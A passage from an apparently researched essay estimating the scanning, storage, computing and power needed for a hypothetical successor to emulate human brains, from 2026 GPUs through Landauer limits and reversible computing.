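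The successor would still have to test the process. Because scanning destroys the brain, a sensible successor would scan mice first, run the results as emulations, and watch whether they learned and behaved normally over weeks or months. It wouldn't know until then whether it had recorded the right things. The first reliable human scan would probably come many months after the successor started work, even if nothing went wrong.

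A successor in a hurry would therefore do better to preserve brains first and scan them later. Preservation takes little energy and storage takes almost none, and the resources needed for a scan could fall by many orders of magnitude while the brains are in storage. But the successor might postpone the resource-intensive step forever, as it might with stored genomes.

### What a scan may miss

A low storage cost doesn't help if the archive lacks essential information. Electron microscope images show the shapes of cells but very little about their chemistry. They don't directly identify most of the receptors at a synapse or the ion channels in a neuron's membrane, which help determine how the cell responds to a signal. They can also miss gap junctions, which are direct electrical connections only about 2 nanometres wide.

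Expansion microscopy can fill in some of this, because technicians can wash the swollen tissue with antibodies that make chosen proteins glow. Researchers have labelled more than 20 proteins in one sample of mouse brain. Each extra colour adds another full set of images, so a scan with 30 colours would produce 72 zettabytes before compression. Schons suggests that an accurate model might need hundreds of labels. Software might be able to predict some of them from the cells' shapes, as LICONN's developers have done for a few synaptic proteins.

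Preservation can remove or distort the evidence. *Ultrastructural analysis of adult mouse neocortex comparing aldehyde perfusion with cryo fixation* (Korogod, Petersen and Knott, 2015) compared chemically fixed mouse brain with tissue frozen very quickly under high pressure. Fixation had shrunk the space between cells, and fewer synaptic vesicles, the packets of chemical signal, appeared in position for release. A correction might be possible if the distortion is regular, but the vesicles bear on how strong a synapse is. Storage causes further losses. *Cryopreservation of aldehyde-fixed whole brains* (Garrood, Keberle and colleagues, 2026) notes that fixed tissue in fluid can keep its structure for decades while some of its molecules gradually stop binding the antibodies used to label them. The paper's protocol for keeping whole fixed brains below freezing is meant as an alternative.

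The rules of learning are even harder to capture. A scan records, at best, the strength of a synapse at one moment, but not how that strength would change after an hour's conversation or a night's sleep, which depends on chains of chemical reactions inside the cell. An emulation without these rules might respond sensibly for a few minutes but couldn't form lasting memories. If the rules were slightly wrong, the person might change gradually over months, as some people do on long-term medication.

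However, these rules are probably much the same in everyone, so a successor could work them out once from cultured neurons or detailed simulations, rather than from the scan, and apply them to every brain. A person's genome would help with the individual differences, since it specifies the exact proteins that the cells make. Storing the genome with the map would add less than one part in a million to the data.

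The record with simpler animals supports both sides. Biologists published the complete wiring of the worm *C. elegans* in 1986, but no one has yet fully emulated its roughly 300 neurons. Schons replies that the worm is unusually hard to emulate because it wriggles too much for anyone to record all its neurons at work. In 2024, a model built on the wiring of the fruit fly's 140,000 neurons reproduced the brain activity behind feeding and grooming reasonably well. But most of the simulated brain was inactive while it did this, and the model couldn't learn.

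Zanichelli and colleagues say it is unresolved which details matter, and Schons expects the first human emulations to combine data from many brains, so they wouldn't be copies of any particular person. A successor that extracted 2.7 petabytes per person today and threw the rest away would be assuming that it had already chosen the right details. Keeping the compressed images would be safer and would take less than half a gram of DNA per person, but they don't show molecules that nobody labelled. The preserved brain holds more information than either, and storing it takes only 0.005 watts, so there is little reason to cut it up before scans of other brains have worked.

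## Running emulations on the hardware of 2026

An emulated person would need only computers and the power to run them. On the chips of 2026, a fairly detailed model of one brain would draw about 14 megawatts (MW), or 140,000 times what a living body uses. Nobody knows whether that model has the right level of detail, and other levels give estimates from under a kilowatt to more than the power of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. The estimates below assume that the successor already has a good enough brain scan. As before, figures without a source are new calculations or standard round values.

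### Why the estimates differ so widely

Neurons communicate in spikes, electrical pulses that last about a millisecond. If only the timing of the spikes matters, a computer can treat each neuron as little more than a leaky counter. If the shape of a neuron's branches or the chemistry inside its synapses also matters, simulating each neuron takes a large calculation.

Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 roadmap for whole brain emulation estimated that emulating one human brain would take between 10¹⁵ and 10³⁰ FLOP/s, depending on the level of detail. In 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues found the requirements still "radically uncertain", because nobody has established which details an emulation can leave out. At the top of that range, emulating one person on H100s would take about 10¹⁹ watts, 60 times the power of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, and emulating eight billion people would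 take the output of more than 200 Suns.

Many other estimates are near the bottom of the range. A simple method counts one operation each time a synapse passes on a spike. With 170 trillion synapses and one to ten spikes a second, that gives 2 × 10¹⁴ to 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) uses 10¹⁵, the preferred figure from Joe Carlsmith's 2020 survey of existing proposals. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) cites estimates of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ from the literature and uses 10¹⁶. It adds that including the processing in a neuron's branches and the slower effects of brain chemistry and non-neuronal cells raises the figure by orders of magnitude.

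*High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) gives a higher range, 8.6 × 10¹⁶ to 1.7 × 10¹⁸, but it assumes that every neuron fires at its physical maximum of 1,000 to 2,000 times a second. Real neurons average a few spikes a second, which would bring the result back to around 10¹⁵.

Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ is an estimate of the computing needed to do the brain's tasks as well as the brain does, which a machine could manage without being any particular person. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. It might imitate the writer's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary didn't mention, it would probably invent one. An emulation would either find the memory or report that it wasn't there. To do so, it has to contain the person's own wiring, which takes far more computing than the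 tasks alone might require.

### Counting the operations

Zanichelli and colleagues work out the requirements of two models, one simple and one moderately complex. In the simple model, each neuron has one variable, its voltage. Incoming spikes push the voltage up, it leaks back towards its resting level, and when it crosses a threshold the neuron fires and resets. Simulating a neuron this way takes 4 to 40 operations per millisecond, so 86 billion neurons would need 3 × 10¹⁴ to 3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s before counting synapses. Each spike that arrives at a synapse produces a current that rises and fades along a fixed curve.

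The moderate model follows the channels in a neuron's membrane that let sodium and potassium through. It also divides the neuron into five compartments, so that the voltage in a branch can differ from the voltage in the cell body. Its synapses tire with use and recover over the next second or so. The computer updates everything 10,000 times a second of brain time, with these results:

| Part of the moderate model | Number | FLOP/s for each | Total FLOP/s |
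|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 8.6 × 10¹⁰ | 3.45 × 10⁶ | 3.0 × 10¹⁷ |
| Synapses | 1.7 × 10¹⁴ | 8.0 × 10⁴ | 1.36 × 10¹⁹ |
| Whole brain | | | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ |

Synapses account for 98 percent of the work, although each one needs only eight operations per update.

An H100 performs about 67 trillion ordinary operations a second, so this model would need some 200,000 of them, drawing 145 MW. The chip also has special circuits that are about fifteen times faster, but they only multiply dense blocks of numbers, and the brain's wiring is extremely sparse. Zanichelli and colleagues compare their total with the theoretical peak of 10²⁰ FLOP/s for xAI's Colossus, a cluster of 100,000 H100s. That peak relies on the special circuits, so the comparison makes emulation look easier than it is. With ordinary operations, the cluster would reach only about half the speed required.

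Neither model includes the long-term learning that lasting memories depend on, the neuromodulators that adjust whole regions of the brain at once, or the brain's non-neuronal cells. Zanichelli and colleagues stress that a highly detailed model might need hundreds of compartments per neuron. With 500 compartments, the neurons alone would take 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, twice as much as all the synapses in the moderate model. Zanichelli and colleagues rule out simulating individual molecules for now, because those simulations typically cover only billionths of a second, or a few millionths at best.

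### Updating synapses only when a spike arrives

Most of those 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations are avoidable. If a synapse receives one spike a second and the computer updates it 10,000 times a second, nearly every update only decays its variables slightly. The decay is exponential, so a variable that starts at *x*₀ has the value *x*₀e^(−*t*/τ) after time *t*, where τ sets how fast it decays. The computer can therefore skip the updates between spikes and calculate the synapse's state in one step when the next spike arrives.

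That step takes about 100 operations, mostly for three exponentials. At one spike a second, each synapse needs 100 FLOP/s instead of 80,000, and all the synapses together need 1.7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. The neurons still need 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, because their voltages change continuously and the equations have no such shortcut. The total falls to 3.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, about 1/44 of the previous figure.

Real programs would save less because spikes arrive in an irregular order, so the chips waste time fetching scattered data and passing spikes to one another. If this tripled the work for each synapse, the total would rise only to 3.5 × 10¹⁷, but nobody has measured the increase for a detailed model running across thousands of chips. Higher firing rates would also reduce the saving.

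Learning adds little arithmetic. A common rule strengthens a synapse when the neuron before it fires just ahead of the neuron after it, which takes perhaps another 100 operations per spike. A more realistic rule might track the calcium in every synapse 100 times a second, adding about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. About 7,000 H100s could still do the total arithmetic. This estimate assumes somebody has worked out the right rules and excludes the computing needed to fit the model to experimental data.

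### Why memory becomes the bottleneck

The chips also have to hold the state of every synapse, whether or not a spike is arriving. At 16 bytes per synapse, that is 2.7 PB, the same size as the stored brain map. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so holding one brain would take 34,000 chips. Learning requires extra variables, which might double the total to 5.4 PB. Storing some of the numbers less precisely could reduce that to 3.5 PB, or roughly 40,000 chips.

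Getting below that means leaving out synapses. Their strengths vary enormously, and many weak ones may contribute little. Dropping the weakest half would reduce the requirement to about 20,000 chips, and dropping three-quarters would reduce it to about 10,000. The 14 MW estimate assumes 20,000 chips at 700 watts each. But nobody has tested such pruning on a detailed model of a brain, and it's worrying if the aim is to keep a particular person. Some weak synapses may be part of a faint memory, or might have grown stronger with use.

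Newer chips make pruning less important. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes of memory and draws up to 1,400 watts. About 12,000 of them could hold the full 3.5 PB and would draw up to about 17 MW.

Cheaper storage wouldn't solve the problem, because the data also has to move quickly. If each synapse receives one spike a second and each spike moves 64 bytes, the chips have to transfer 11 PB every second. Reading data that fast would take almost 800,000 of the fastest solid-state drives, and far more in practice because the drives read in large blocks. Twenty thousand H100s could transfer 60 PB a second at their peak, but scattered access might reduce this to between 6 and 18 PB, which might not be enough. If the computer updated every synapse at every step, the reads alone would come to 27 exabytes a second and require nine million H100s.

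This imbalance has been growing for decades. Zanichelli and colleagues compare Japan's Earth Simulator in 2004 with the American supercomputer El Capitan, which is about 42,000 times faster but has only 540 times as much memory. El Capitan's 5.4 PB of fast memory would just about hold an emulation of one person with learning and no pruning. The machine draws around 30 MW, and a typical supercomputer of its class costs $600 million.

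Schons also estimates that a human brain would need 20,000 chips, but assumes the simplest possible neurons and expects the chips to spend most of their time moving data. The Allen Institute, a research centre in Seattle, wrote in May 2026 that a human emulation would need roughly an entire data centre and was probably a few decades away.

### The largest simulations so far

Researchers have already run models with as many neurons as a human brain. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2022) describes one from Fudan University in Shanghai with 86 billion simple neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses. It ran on 14,012 graphics chips with 16 gigabytes of memory each. Simulating one second of brain time took 65 seconds when the neurons fired 7 times a second on average and 119 seconds when they fired 30 times, so the often-quoted speed of 1/120 of real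 time is the slowest case.

The Fudan model's structure came from medical scans of one of the researchers. The scans show how strongly brain regions connect but not which neurons do, so the program filled in the individual connections at random. To set the synapse strengths, the team fitted a smaller model of 200 million neurons to the scans and drew the values for the full model from the same distributions. The fitted model had an average correlation of 0.93 with the blood-flow signals of the resting brain. While the same researcher rated pictures, the average correlation across the brain was 0.53.

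Reproducing blood flow region by region falls far short of reproducing a person. The Fudan model does not learn and ignores the time signals take to travel, both of which Lu and colleagues list as limitations. It also has about 560 synapses per neuron, whereas a total of 170 trillion synapses would give almost 2,000.

*CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer model with about twice as many synapses. The model has 86 billion simple neurons and 100 trillion synapses, and ran on 18,432 nodes of LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. The simulation sustained 24.4 petaFLOP/s, only about 1 percent of those nodes' peak, because the work consists mainly of fetching scattered data and sending tiny messages. Messages averaged 357 bytes, while the network works best with packets of several kilobytes.

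CerebroSim can also save memory by regenerating synapses whenever a neuron fires, instead of storing them all. This works because the program drew the synapses at random and never changes them, so the original random seed reproduces them exactly. In tests on part of the brain, regenerating them and using a more compact index cut memory use by almost four-fifths. The method would not work for a real person, because experience has shaped their wiring and no short seed would reproduce it.

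Simulations that store every synapse individually show how much memory emulating a real person would need. *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues, 2025) describes one with 230 million neurons and 2.59 trillion synapses, which used 1,024 chips with 64 gigabytes each. At the same density, 170 trillion synapses would fill about 67,000 of those chips. This provides a check on the estimate of 40,000 H100s, which have a little more memory each. The paper's extrapolations suggest that the German supercomputer JUPITER could hold a network of 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, about the size of the human cortex. This is a projection from smaller runs, although Futurism's *Computer Brain* describes it as something the team had demonstrated.

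The more detailed a simulation is, the smaller the brain a given machine can handle. The Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* describes a model of the whole mouse cortex with 9 million detailed neurons and 26 billion synapses. According to Feng and colleagues, the simulation used 145,728 nodes of the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, nearly the entire machine. A human brain has almost 10,000 times as many neurons. Fugaku draws about 30 MW, so simulating one human brain in the same detail could take close to 300 GW, and it still might not run in real time.

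### Checking the power against measurements

Measured energy use gives a second way to estimate the power, without counting chips. Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators*, simulated the tissue under one square millimetre of cortical surface, with 77,000 simple neurons and 300 million synapses. They used four processors that keep all their data on the chip. Delivering one spike to one synapse took 13 billionths of a joule, including a share of the energy used by the rest of the simulation. They cite 74 billionths for a high-end graphics card.

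With 170 trillion synapses each receiving one spike a second, those figures come to 2.2 MW and 13 MW. At the 3.2 spikes a second in their model, they rise to 7 MW and 40 MW. The 14 MW estimate is well inside this range, although these neurons are much simpler than the ones it assumes and their synapses don't learn.

Chips designed to imitate neurons might do better. Intel's Hala Point system has room for 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses and draws at most 2,600 watts. About 1,300 such systems would have enough synapses for one person and would draw 3.5 MW. But Schöfmann and colleagues point out that this family of chips restricts the precision of the synapses and the behaviour of the neurons, so the moderate model might not fit on them.

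If each of its chips drew 300 watts, the Fudan run, by contrast, used 270 to 500 million joules per second of brain time. That is 20 to 35 times the energy in the 14 MW estimate, for a much simpler brain. Meeting the estimate would therefore require both better hardware and considerably better software than the Fudan team had.

The 14 MW figure is also low because it covers only the chips. A standard server with eight H100s draws up to 10.2 kW, or almost 1.3 kW per chip, and cooling adds more. The whole installation would use about 30 MW. A virtual body and surroundings would add almost no power, since a few graphics chips can already simulate a body's movements and draw a convincing scene.

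### How fast an emulation could run

An emulation's speed is limited by how quickly the chips can complete each step, because every chip has to finish one step before the next can begin. In real time, a step of the moderate model lasts 100 microseconds. With 20,000 H100s, each chip would hold 4.3 million neurons and need about 22 microseconds per step to update them. Even ignoring communication between chips, the emulated person could therefore live at most four or five times faster than a biological human, or perhaps nine times with less precise arithmetic. At 100 times normal speed, each step would last one microsecond, which is about how long a message takes to make one hop in LineShine's network.

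Spreading the work over more processors eventually stops helping. Schöfmann and colleagues ran their small patch of cortex 22.7 times faster than real time on four processors, but no more than 15.6 times faster on eight.

Running people slowly or part of the time is easier. A successor could pause an emulation, move its data to cheap storage and use the chips for someone else. The paused person would notice nothing, but would also not be living. Keeping a living person at the bare standard takes 2 kW around the clock. A day's worth of that energy would run the same person as an emulation for 12 seconds. A day's worth at the comfortable standard, 100 kW, would run them for about 10 minutes.

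### Emulating eight billion people

Emulating eight billion people at 20,000 chips each would take 1.6 × 10¹⁴ H100s and 1.1 × 10¹⁷ watts. That much power is almost two-thirds of the sunlight that reaches the Earth and about 5,900 times the world's energy supply. Forecasts put the world's stock of AI chips at around 40 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, enough to emulate 2,000 people if the chips were used for nothing else. Renting 20,000 chips at $2 an hour each would cost $350 million per person per year, so the entire output of the world economy could pay for about 340,000 people.

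| One person as | H100s | Power per person | Power for eight billion | Compared with sunlight reaching the Earth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A living person, bare standard | none | 2 kW | 16 TW | 0.00009 |
| A living person, comfortable standard | none | 100 kW | 800 TW | 0.005 |
| A machine that matches the brain's tasks, at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 1 to 15 | 0.7 to 10 kW | 6 to 84 TW | 0.00003 to 0.0005 |
| An emulation with a quarter of the synapses | 10,000 | 7 MW | 5.6 × 10¹⁶ W | 0.3 |
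| An emulation with half of the synapses | 20,000 | 14 MW | 1.1 × 10¹⁷ W | 0.6 |
| An emulation with all of the synapses | 40,000 | 28 MW | 2.2 × 10¹⁷ W | 1.3 |
| Moderate model updated at every step, arithmetic only | 200,000 | 145 MW | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ W | 7 |
| The same, including memory traffic | 9 million | 6.3 GW | 5 × 10¹⁹ W | 300 |

The successor could not put all these computers on Earth and keep the planet habitable, because their waste heat would nearly equal what the planet absorbs from the Sun and would warm the surface by around 50°C.

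Emulating a person on 2026 hardware would take more material than housing them in a bare habitat, but much less than in a comfortable one. A server weighs about 16 kilograms per H100, which comes to more than 300 tonnes per person. A place in the bare habitat takes 100 tonnes, and a place in the comfortable one takes 10,000.

Emulation could use as little power as life support only if Carlsmith's figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to emulate a person. One H100 can reach that speed if the work suits its tensor cores; otherwise it takes about fifteen. At one chip each, eight billion people would need 5.6 terawatts, or 30 percent of the world's present energy supply. That is a third of the power needed to keep them alive at the bare standard, but seven times what their bodies use.

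But the FLOP/s figure leaves out memory. One H100 has 80 gigabytes, enough for one bit per 270 synapses, so an emulation would fit on it only if the person could survive losing almost all synaptic detail. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* allows 10¹⁵ bytes for the memory of one brain, which would fill the memory of 12,500 H100s. It also warns against reading its FLOP/s figure as enough to reproduce a human mind.

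A successor might be able to compress a person by running a full emulation for a while and training a much smaller network to imitate it, as developers already do with large AI models. The small network might respond like the original for a few seconds or minutes. But checking that it would also change its mind, fall in love or grieve as the original would over ten years could require running the full emulation for ten years first. Even then, the result might be closer to the diary model than to the person.

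On present hardware, keeping people alive takes far less power than emulating them. The 14 MW emulation uses 7,000 times as much power as a living person at the bare standard and 140 times as much as one at the comfortable standard. With solar collectors that are one-third efficient, eight billion emulations would need about twice the sunlight that now falls on the Earth. Even leaving the whole Earth alone would therefore take less sunlight, and that sunlight would support the forests and the whales as well as people.

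## Running emulations on far more efficient hardware

An emulation uses less power than a living person once its computer performs enough operations per joule. This break-even efficiency is the FLOP/s that the brain model needs divided by the watts that the person uses. For a model that needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and a body that uses 100 watts, it is 10¹³ operations per joule. Some 2026 chips already reach that efficiency for one narrow kind of arithmetic, but more detailed models need an efficiency 600 to 30,000 times higher. Figures without a source are new calculations or standard round values.

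### Break-even efficiency

The table uses three brain estimates from the previous section. The lowest is Carlsmith's figure for performing the brain's tasks. The middle one is roughly what the moderate model with learning needs if the computer updates synapses only when spikes arrive. The highest allows for neurons with 500 compartments each.

| FLOP/s per brain | Operations per joule to match a body (100 W) | To match bare life support (2 kW) | To match comfortable life support (100 kW) |
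|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | 10¹³ | 5 × 10¹¹ | 10¹⁰ |
| 6 × 10¹⁷ | 6 × 10¹⁵ | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 6 × 10¹² |
| 3 × 10¹⁹ | 3 × 10¹⁷ | 1.5 × 10¹⁶ | 3 × 10¹⁴ |

For a successor choosing between emulations and enclosed habitats, the two life-support columns are a fairer comparison than the 100-watt one.

NVIDIA publishes specifications for a 100-megawatt site with 40,000 of its Rubin chips. Chips use only about 40 percent of the power in an AI data centre, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, so the figures here count the whole site's power. The site performs 5 × 10¹⁰ ordinary 32-bit operations per joule. The chips' special circuits for multiplying dense blocks of numbers perform 1.6 × 10¹² operations per joule with 16-bit numbers and 1.4 × 10¹³ with 4-bit numbers.

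At the 4-bit rate, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would take 71 watts, less than a human body uses. But a 4-bit number has 16 possible values, and the brain's sparse wiring doesn't suit arithmetic on dense blocks of numbers. With ordinary arithmetic, emulating the three brains in the table would draw 19 kW, 12 MW and 580 MW.

Memory has to improve too. The Rubin site has 12 petabytes of fast memory, enough for three people at 3.5 petabytes each, so each person would use a third of the site's power, or 33 MW. Moving data also takes energy. The emulation described earlier transfers 11 petabytes a second, and reading a bit from a present-day memory chip takes about 5 × 10⁻¹² joules, so the transfers alone would draw 440 kW. To keep them within 100 watts, each bit would have to take about 10⁻¹⁵ joules.

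### How far ordinary chips can improve

The efficiency of leading AI chips has grown by about 40 percent a year, according to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). If that continued from the Rubin site's 16-bit rate, chips would reach the three thresholds for matching a body in about 5, 24 and 36 years. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic has improved more slowly, doubling every 2.7 years, and at that rate reaching the thresholds would take 21, 46 and 61 years. Even those estimates may be optimistic, since the Rubin site does only about 15 percent more ordinary arithmetic per joule than a site full of H100s. Most of the recent gains have been in low-precision matrix arithmetic instead.

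The trend will also reach a limit. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimated this limit for CMOS, the silicon technology in nearly all present chips. They added the energy needed to switch transistors to the energy needed to charge the wires between them. For switching, they assumed 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules per switch and 30 to 3,000 switches per 4-bit operation. The energy needed to charge the wires is proportional to their length and to the square of the voltage, and they assumed 12.5 to 190 nanometres of wire per transistor and 0.1 to 0.6 volts. They found that leaking current was small enough to ignore.

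Sampling at random from these ranges gave a central estimate of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. The energy for a multiplication grows roughly with the square of the number of bits, so this corresponds to 2.9 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations per joule, about 207 times the efficiency of an H100. Chips would reach that level in about 15 years if efficiency improved by 40 percent a year.

At that ceiling, the three brains would draw about 3 watts, 2 kW and 100 kW. The last two figures happen to match the bare and comfortable standards of life support. The best conventional chips could therefore run a moderately detailed emulation on about as much power as it takes to support a person in a bare habitat, provided that memory kept up. This estimate could easily be five times too high or too low, and 32-bit arithmetic would take four times as much power.

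### The Landauer limit

The ceiling for CMOS assumes that chips throw away the energy of every signal. Physics sets a much lower minimum. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit releases heat of at least

*E* = *kT* ln 2,

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and *T* is the absolute temperature. Before the erasure, the bit could be 0 or 1, and afterwards it is certainly 0. The memory has therefore lost some entropy, or disorder. Total entropy can't fall, so at least as much has to go into the surroundings, usually as heat. At a room temperature of 300 kelvin, the limit is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit. (Ho and colleagues give 4 × 10⁻²¹, which leaves out the factor of ln 2, but this hardly affects their result.) Physicists tested the principle in 2012 by erasing the position of a microscopic glass bead in a laser trap. The more slowly they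 did it, the closer the heat came to Landauer's figure.

Most logic gates erase information. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both of its inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from any of three input combinations, and the gate keeps no record of which, as *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) explains. With random inputs, it loses 1.2 bits on average. Multiplying two 32-bit numbers takes over a thousand gates and adders that each lose about this much, so doing it gate by gate erases at least 1,000 bits. If the computer could clear its intermediate results without erasing them, the multiplication would lose only about 32 bits, because 64 go in and 32 come out.

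| FLOP/s per brain | 32 bits per operation, at the limit | 1,000 bits per operation, at the limit | 1,000 bits per operation, losing 40*kT* each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | 0.0001 W | 0.003 W | 0.2 W |
| 6 × 10¹⁷ | 0.06 W | 1.7 W | 100 W |
| 3 × 10¹⁹ | 3 W | 86 W | 5 kW |

At the highest of the three estimates, a computer that worked at the limit and erased 1,000 bits per operation would use almost as much power as a human body. The roadmap's extreme of 10³⁰ FLOP/s would take nearly 3 gigawatts even if the computer erased only one bit per operation.

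The last column allows for reliability. Heat can push a bit over an energy barrier of height *E* with a probability of about e^(−*E*/*kT*) per attempt. If the barrier is only *kT* ln 2, that probability is one half, which makes the bit useless. A barrier of 40*kT* reduces the probability to 4 × 10⁻¹⁸. Michael Frank, an engineer who works on reversible computing, points out that conventional circuits erase a bit by discarding all of this signal energy. More careful methods can get closer to the limit, but they take longer and need energy for their controls.

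Living cells work near the Landauer limit, which suggests that machines can too. *Rebuilding the Habitable Zone from the Bottom Up with Computational Zones* (2023) reports that adding one amino acid to a protein takes about ten times the Landauer energy, to within an order of magnitude. It also estimates that a swarm around the Sun at 290 kelvin could perform about 10⁴⁷ irreversible bit operations a second. That would be enough to emulate about 3 × 10²⁴ people, using the table's highest estimate of the computation each person needs.

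*Energetics of the brain and AI* (Sandberg, 2016) divides the brain's 20 watts by the Landauer limit at body temperature to find how many bits it could erase per second. The paper puts this limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, at 1.3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, but the correct figure is 3.0 × 10⁻²¹. With that correction, the brain can erase at most 7 × 10²¹ bits a second, or about 40 million per synapse. A standard model of ion channels takes 1.2 million operations a second, so a computer that ran it for every synapse could erase about 33 bits per operation before it used more energy than the brain. Even the best conventional hardware would therefore use little less energy than the brain to run an emulation at that level of detail.

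However, a brain may lose far less information. Sandberg cites a study of a simple neuron model that lost about one bit per neuron per spike. For a whole brain in which each neuron spikes once a second, erasing only those bits would take 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ watts. Sandberg calls this a very weak lower bound, and nobody knows how to build a computer that erases nothing else.

### Colder computers

The Landauer limit falls in proportion to temperature, so a computer at 30 kelvin could erase ten times as many bits per joule as one at 300. To get this saving, the computer has to give off its heat at the low temperature. If it is refrigerated to *T*c in surroundings at *T*h, even an ideal refrigerator uses enough work to raise the total energy per bit from *kT*c ln 2 to *kT*h ln 2, which cancels the saving.

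A black surface radiates heat in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature. At 30 kelvin, the computer produces a tenth of the heat, but its radiator sheds only a ten-thousandth as much per square metre and so needs a thousand times the area. The radiator for the 86-watt emulation would grow from 0.2 square metres to nearly 190. It would also need shade, because an unshaded black object would be that cold only at almost three times Neptune's distance from the Sun.

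The lowest temperature hardware can approach in deep space by radiating its heat away is about 2.7 kelvin, the temperature of the cosmic background radiation left over from the early universe. *Type III Societies (Apparently) Do Not Exist* (2016) describes a proposal to approach it with nested swarms, each running on the waste heat of the one inside it. But *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* finds little or no advantage in nesting, and concludes that a successor with a limited amount of matter would usually do best with a small, hot swarm. Within the Solar System, running cold therefore seems to require a lot of equipment to gain a modest amount of power.

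### Reversible computing

Landauer's limit applies only when a computer erases information. In 1973 the physicist Charles Bennett showed that a computer can do any calculation without erasing its intermediate results. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017) summarises how the computer stores every intermediate result, copies out the answer, and then runs all the steps backwards until it returns to its original state. Only setting up the inputs and writing the answer unavoidably use energy.

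An emulation could apply this at every time step. The computer would work out each neuron's new state, copy it, reverse the calculation to clear the working, and erase the old state. The moderate model has about 640 bits of state per neuron and runs 10,000 steps a second, so it would erase 5.5 × 10¹⁷ bits a second. At room temperature, this would take 1.6 milliwatts, about a thousandth of what the same model would use if it erased bits gate by gate, although the reversal roughly doubles the arithmetic.

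The main drawback is that the hardware must run slowly. Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, note that even the best physical models of reversible computers lose energy to something like friction, and that the loss per gate operation is inversely proportional to the time the operation takes. If a chip runs at half speed, each operation wastes half as much energy and the chip does half as many per second, so its power falls to a quarter. Two such chips then do the original work for half the power, as Hannah Earley of the start-up Vaire Computing explains in an article by FirstPrinciples. In general, doing the same work with *n* times less power takes *n* times as many chips.

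An emulation can run on slow chips because the brain is slow and does most things in parallel. One step of the moderate model lasts 100 microseconds, which is 183,000 clock cycles on an H100. If the longest chain of calculations in a step took 1,000 cycles, the clock could run 183 times slower and the person would still live in real time. This would require enough circuits to update all the neurons at once. If that meant 183 times as much equipment as the 20,000-chip emulation, and the chips were no lighter, it would weigh nearly 60,000 tonnes, six times as much as a place in a comfortable habitat.

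Development of practical reversible hardware has barely begun. Vaire's test chip, Ice River, changes its voltages gradually and recovers some of the energy. In Vaire's own test, it used about 30 percent less energy than a conventional chip doing the same computations, according to Science News' *Low power, high tech*. The company's goal is an AI processor nearly 4,000 times as efficient as a conventional one (eeNews Europe's *Vaire co-founders discuss adiabatic reversible computing*). If the whole 14 MW emulation became that much more efficient, it would draw about 3.5 kW, still somewhat more than a person at the bare standard.

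### A virtual body and world

An emulated person needs something to see and do. Bostrom's 2003 paper *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?* estimates the bandwidth of the human senses at about 10⁸ bits a second and treats the computing needed to supply them as negligible next to the brain's. Even if each bit took 10,000 operations to produce, that would be 10¹² FLOP/s, a thousandth of the lowest brain estimate. Bostrom's rough figure for simulating all of human history, 10³³ to 10³⁶ operations, therefore counts only the brains. At the Landauer limit, with 1,000 bits erased per operation, 10³⁶ operations would use less than two days of the world's present energy supply.

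A virtual Earth takes less computation if it leaves things out. It doesn't need an interior, distant stars can be very simple, and the computer can fill in microscopic detail only when someone looks through a microscope. Many people can also share one world, so the computer only has to simulate the weather and scenery once for all of them.

Simulating a person's body could take more computation than simulating their surroundings. Zanichelli and colleagues ask whether a generic virtual body is enough, or whether preserving someone's identity and memories would require a copy of their own body, including its biochemistry. A human body has roughly 30 trillion cells, so a crude model that spent 1,000 operations a second on each would need 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. That is 5 percent of the middle estimate for the brain but 30 times the lowest, so if the brain needed only the lowest estimate, a detailed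 body would take more computation than the brain.

Emulating animals' minds would also add to the total. A dog has over 2 billion neurons, so emulating one in the same detail as a human would take perhaps a fortieth as much computing. A virtual forest full of emulated animals might use more computing than the people walking through it, so a successor trying to save power would be tempted to fill it with imitation animals that have no minds.

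### Slowing and pausing

An emulation that runs at a fraction of normal speed needs the same fraction of the power, as long as other work can use the hardware while the emulation is paused. On 2026 hardware, 2 kW supports 12 seconds of emulated life a day, or little more than an hour a year. People living at that rate wouldn't feel any slower, but they would see the outside world change a great deal within a few hours of their own time.

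A successor can run an emulation at any speed from zero, which amounts to archiving it, up to real time, or somewhat faster with suitable hardware, and can change the speed later. A promise to keep people running therefore means very little unless it includes a minimum speed. Speed also affects whom emulated people can talk to. At one seven-thousandth of normal speed, a conversation that lasts ten minutes for the emulated person would last seven weeks for someone outside.

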